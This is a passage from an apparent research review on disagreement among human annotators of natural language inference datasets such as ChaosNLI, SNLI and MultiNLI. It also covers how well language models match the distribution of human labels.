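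The table counts each label once per pair. The last column requires at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Labels | Before the second round | Accepted by their own authors | Accepted by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 177 |
| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 335 |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 130 |
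| All | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the labels were mistakes by this rule. The remaining labels still average 1.5 per pair, so much of the variation remained after annotators had checked their own work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators found errors of their own in 188 of the 500 pairs. But only 129 labels were removed, so at most 129 pairs can have lost a label, and 188 seems to be the number of rejected explanations.

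The rule may count a label as a mistake when the annotator was persuaded by reading three other explanations rather than careless, and it misses mistakes that annotators still defend. The pairs also come from the most disputed part of MultiNLI, so the 15% does not apply to the whole corpus.

### Why judges choose different labels

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, used the *LiTEx* categories to sort the VariErr explanations and 1,404 explanations that crowd workers had written for 122 MultiNLI pairs. Explanations based on wording or grammar mostly supported entailment. Explanations based on something missing from the premise mostly supported neutral, which is close to true by definition. World-knowledge explanations were spread fairly evenly over the three labels.

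People also differ in how readily they use such knowledge. Among crowd workers who had labelled mostly the same pairs, one relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. In one pair, the premise is that an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One worker chose contradiction, reasoning that people who write about a subject usually know something about it, so the hypothesis was much more likely to be false. Another chose neutral because the text doesn't establish whether the hunches were realistic. The first worker accepted a probable inference and the second wanted a certain one, as in the two readings of the burning car.

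Researchers have started to look in language models for the variety seen in human judgments. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the statements for and against each label from a model's written reasoning to explain why people might choose different labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a shared task that added NLI and no longer scores systems on a single correct label. Systems instead predict the distribution of human answers or the answers of individual judges.

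### How closely models match the spread of answers

The models of 2020 were poor at predicting how human answers were distributed. Nie and colleagues measured the distance between a model's probabilities for the three labels and the shares of human answers, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The answers of a second group of 100 people were 0.06 from those of the first on SNLI and 0.07 on MultiNLI. The best model was 0.22 away on SNLI. On MultiNLI, no model beat a uniform guess of one third for each label, which was 0.30 away. The larger Llama models later came closer to the human answers.

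*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and found that reasoning before answering raised accuracy on SNLI for all seven, to between 75% and 78%, but lowered it on MultiNLI for five. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that the others had written. On MultiNLI, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, so it largely determined which label the model ranked first. The model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in distance from the human answers, so the model's own tendencies largely determined how it divided probability among the labels.

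Combining several models doesn't reproduce the spread either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the votes of nine language models with ChaosNLI's human answers, using the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_c|p_c-q_c|,$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of the models and of the people that chose label $c$. If people split 65 to 35 and all nine models choose the more popular label, the distance is 0.35. The average was 0.19 on the third of the pairs with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Nine votes are a small sample, though. Even nine people drawn at random would miss an evenly split vote by about 0.14 on average, so only part of the distance comes from models agreeing with each other too much.

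### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a model that always agreed with the majority of people could not score 100% if some official labels differ from the majority's choice. The labels that ChaosNLI overturned would lower its score by about 4 points on the full SNLI development set and 5 on MultiNLI's. Its accuracy could be at most about 96% and 95%, and lower if some labels with four or five original votes would also change. In a pilot with 50 judges per pair, even SNLI pairs whose five original labels matched showed some disagreement, with an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed pairs. Fine-tuned models have reached about 92% on MultiNLI, so a good part of the remaining gap to 100% could come from the labels.

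The ceiling is much lower on the disputed pairs. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each source, and the first row of the table shows how often this group's majority label matched each set of labels.

| Answers from | SNLI, official label | SNLI, new majority | MultiNLI, official label | MultiNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a second 100 people | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |
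| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

On MultiNLI's official labels, both models score about as well as the majority vote of 100 people, whose score has a standard error of about three points, so accuracy on these labels can't show that the models are worse than people. When the majority vote replaces the official labels, however, the models trail people by 16 to 23 points on MultiNLI and by 15 to 27 on SNLI. Doubtful labels explain some of the recorded errors on disputed pairs, but not most of this gap.

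The new majority can also be wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this way of labelling "entailment by democracy" and objects that it gives no standard for whether an inference is correct. In one example from Jiang and de Marneffe, the premise states that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 judges answered entailment. Judges also tend to accept hypotheses that reuse many of the premise's words, the same shortcut that HANS exposed in models. A model that copies the judges' habits therefore gains accuracy on these labels without reasoning any better.

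### Whether phrase-level pairs are less disputed

Jiang and de Marneffe come closest to measuring this. They sorted 450 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs by the likely source of disagreement. "Lexical" covers pairs whose label depends on what a word means, or on a loose relation between two words, such as whether advances in technology include advances in electronics. "Probabilistic enrichment" covers inferences that are likely but not certain, such as the one about Sir James. On average, the majority label got 66.0 of 100 votes for the 124 lexical pairs and 64.6 for the 165 probabilistic ones. The difference of 1.4 votes has a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

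The sample contains only pairs that had already divided the original judges, so it doesn't show that the two kinds are equally disputed in general. If phrase-level pairs usually get unanimous labels, most of them would have been left out of the sample. "Lexical" also refers mainly to single words, so it would not cover the step from placing an order to buying something.

Two other observations suggest that plain paraphrases are less disputed. Among the 11 pairs for which Jiang and de Marneffe found no source of disagreement, the entailments were paraphrases or cases where one sentence contained the other. In *X-PARADE* (2023), a data set of paragraphs in different languages on the same topics, annotators marked what was the same, what was new and what a reader could infer. They agreed strongly on the same and new content but less on the inferable content. A direct comparison would need many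 judges for phrase-level and world-knowledge pairs that had not been filtered by agreement, which none of these studies has.

### Errors on which people agree

Disagreement over labels can't explain models' failures on tests that people find easy. For the one-word replacement test, Glockner and colleagues avoided asking workers to judge how certain an inference must be. They asked each worker whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the second added information, and whether it was ungrammatical or otherwise incorrect, then derived the label from the answers. The workers' kappa was 0.61, which implies that two workers agreed about 91% of the time, since 87% of the pairs are contradictions and chance agreement alone would be about 78%. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, against 65.6% for ESIM.

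The case is even clearer for grammar. Linguists made few mistakes on HANS, while the models tested alongside them got most of the pairs wrong where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. Whether "follows" is read strictly or loosely, "the doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer saw the doctor", and a sentence about a woman preparing soup does not entail that a soup bowl prepared her.

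Some world-knowledge errors are just as clear. Few judges would dispute the correct label for the pair about the length of a forearm, which all 100 BERT runs got wrong. A test of background knowledge could be limited to pairs with such clear labels. Nie and colleagues used pairs of this kind for their quality checks, keeping only those on which more than 95% of 50 judges chose the same label.
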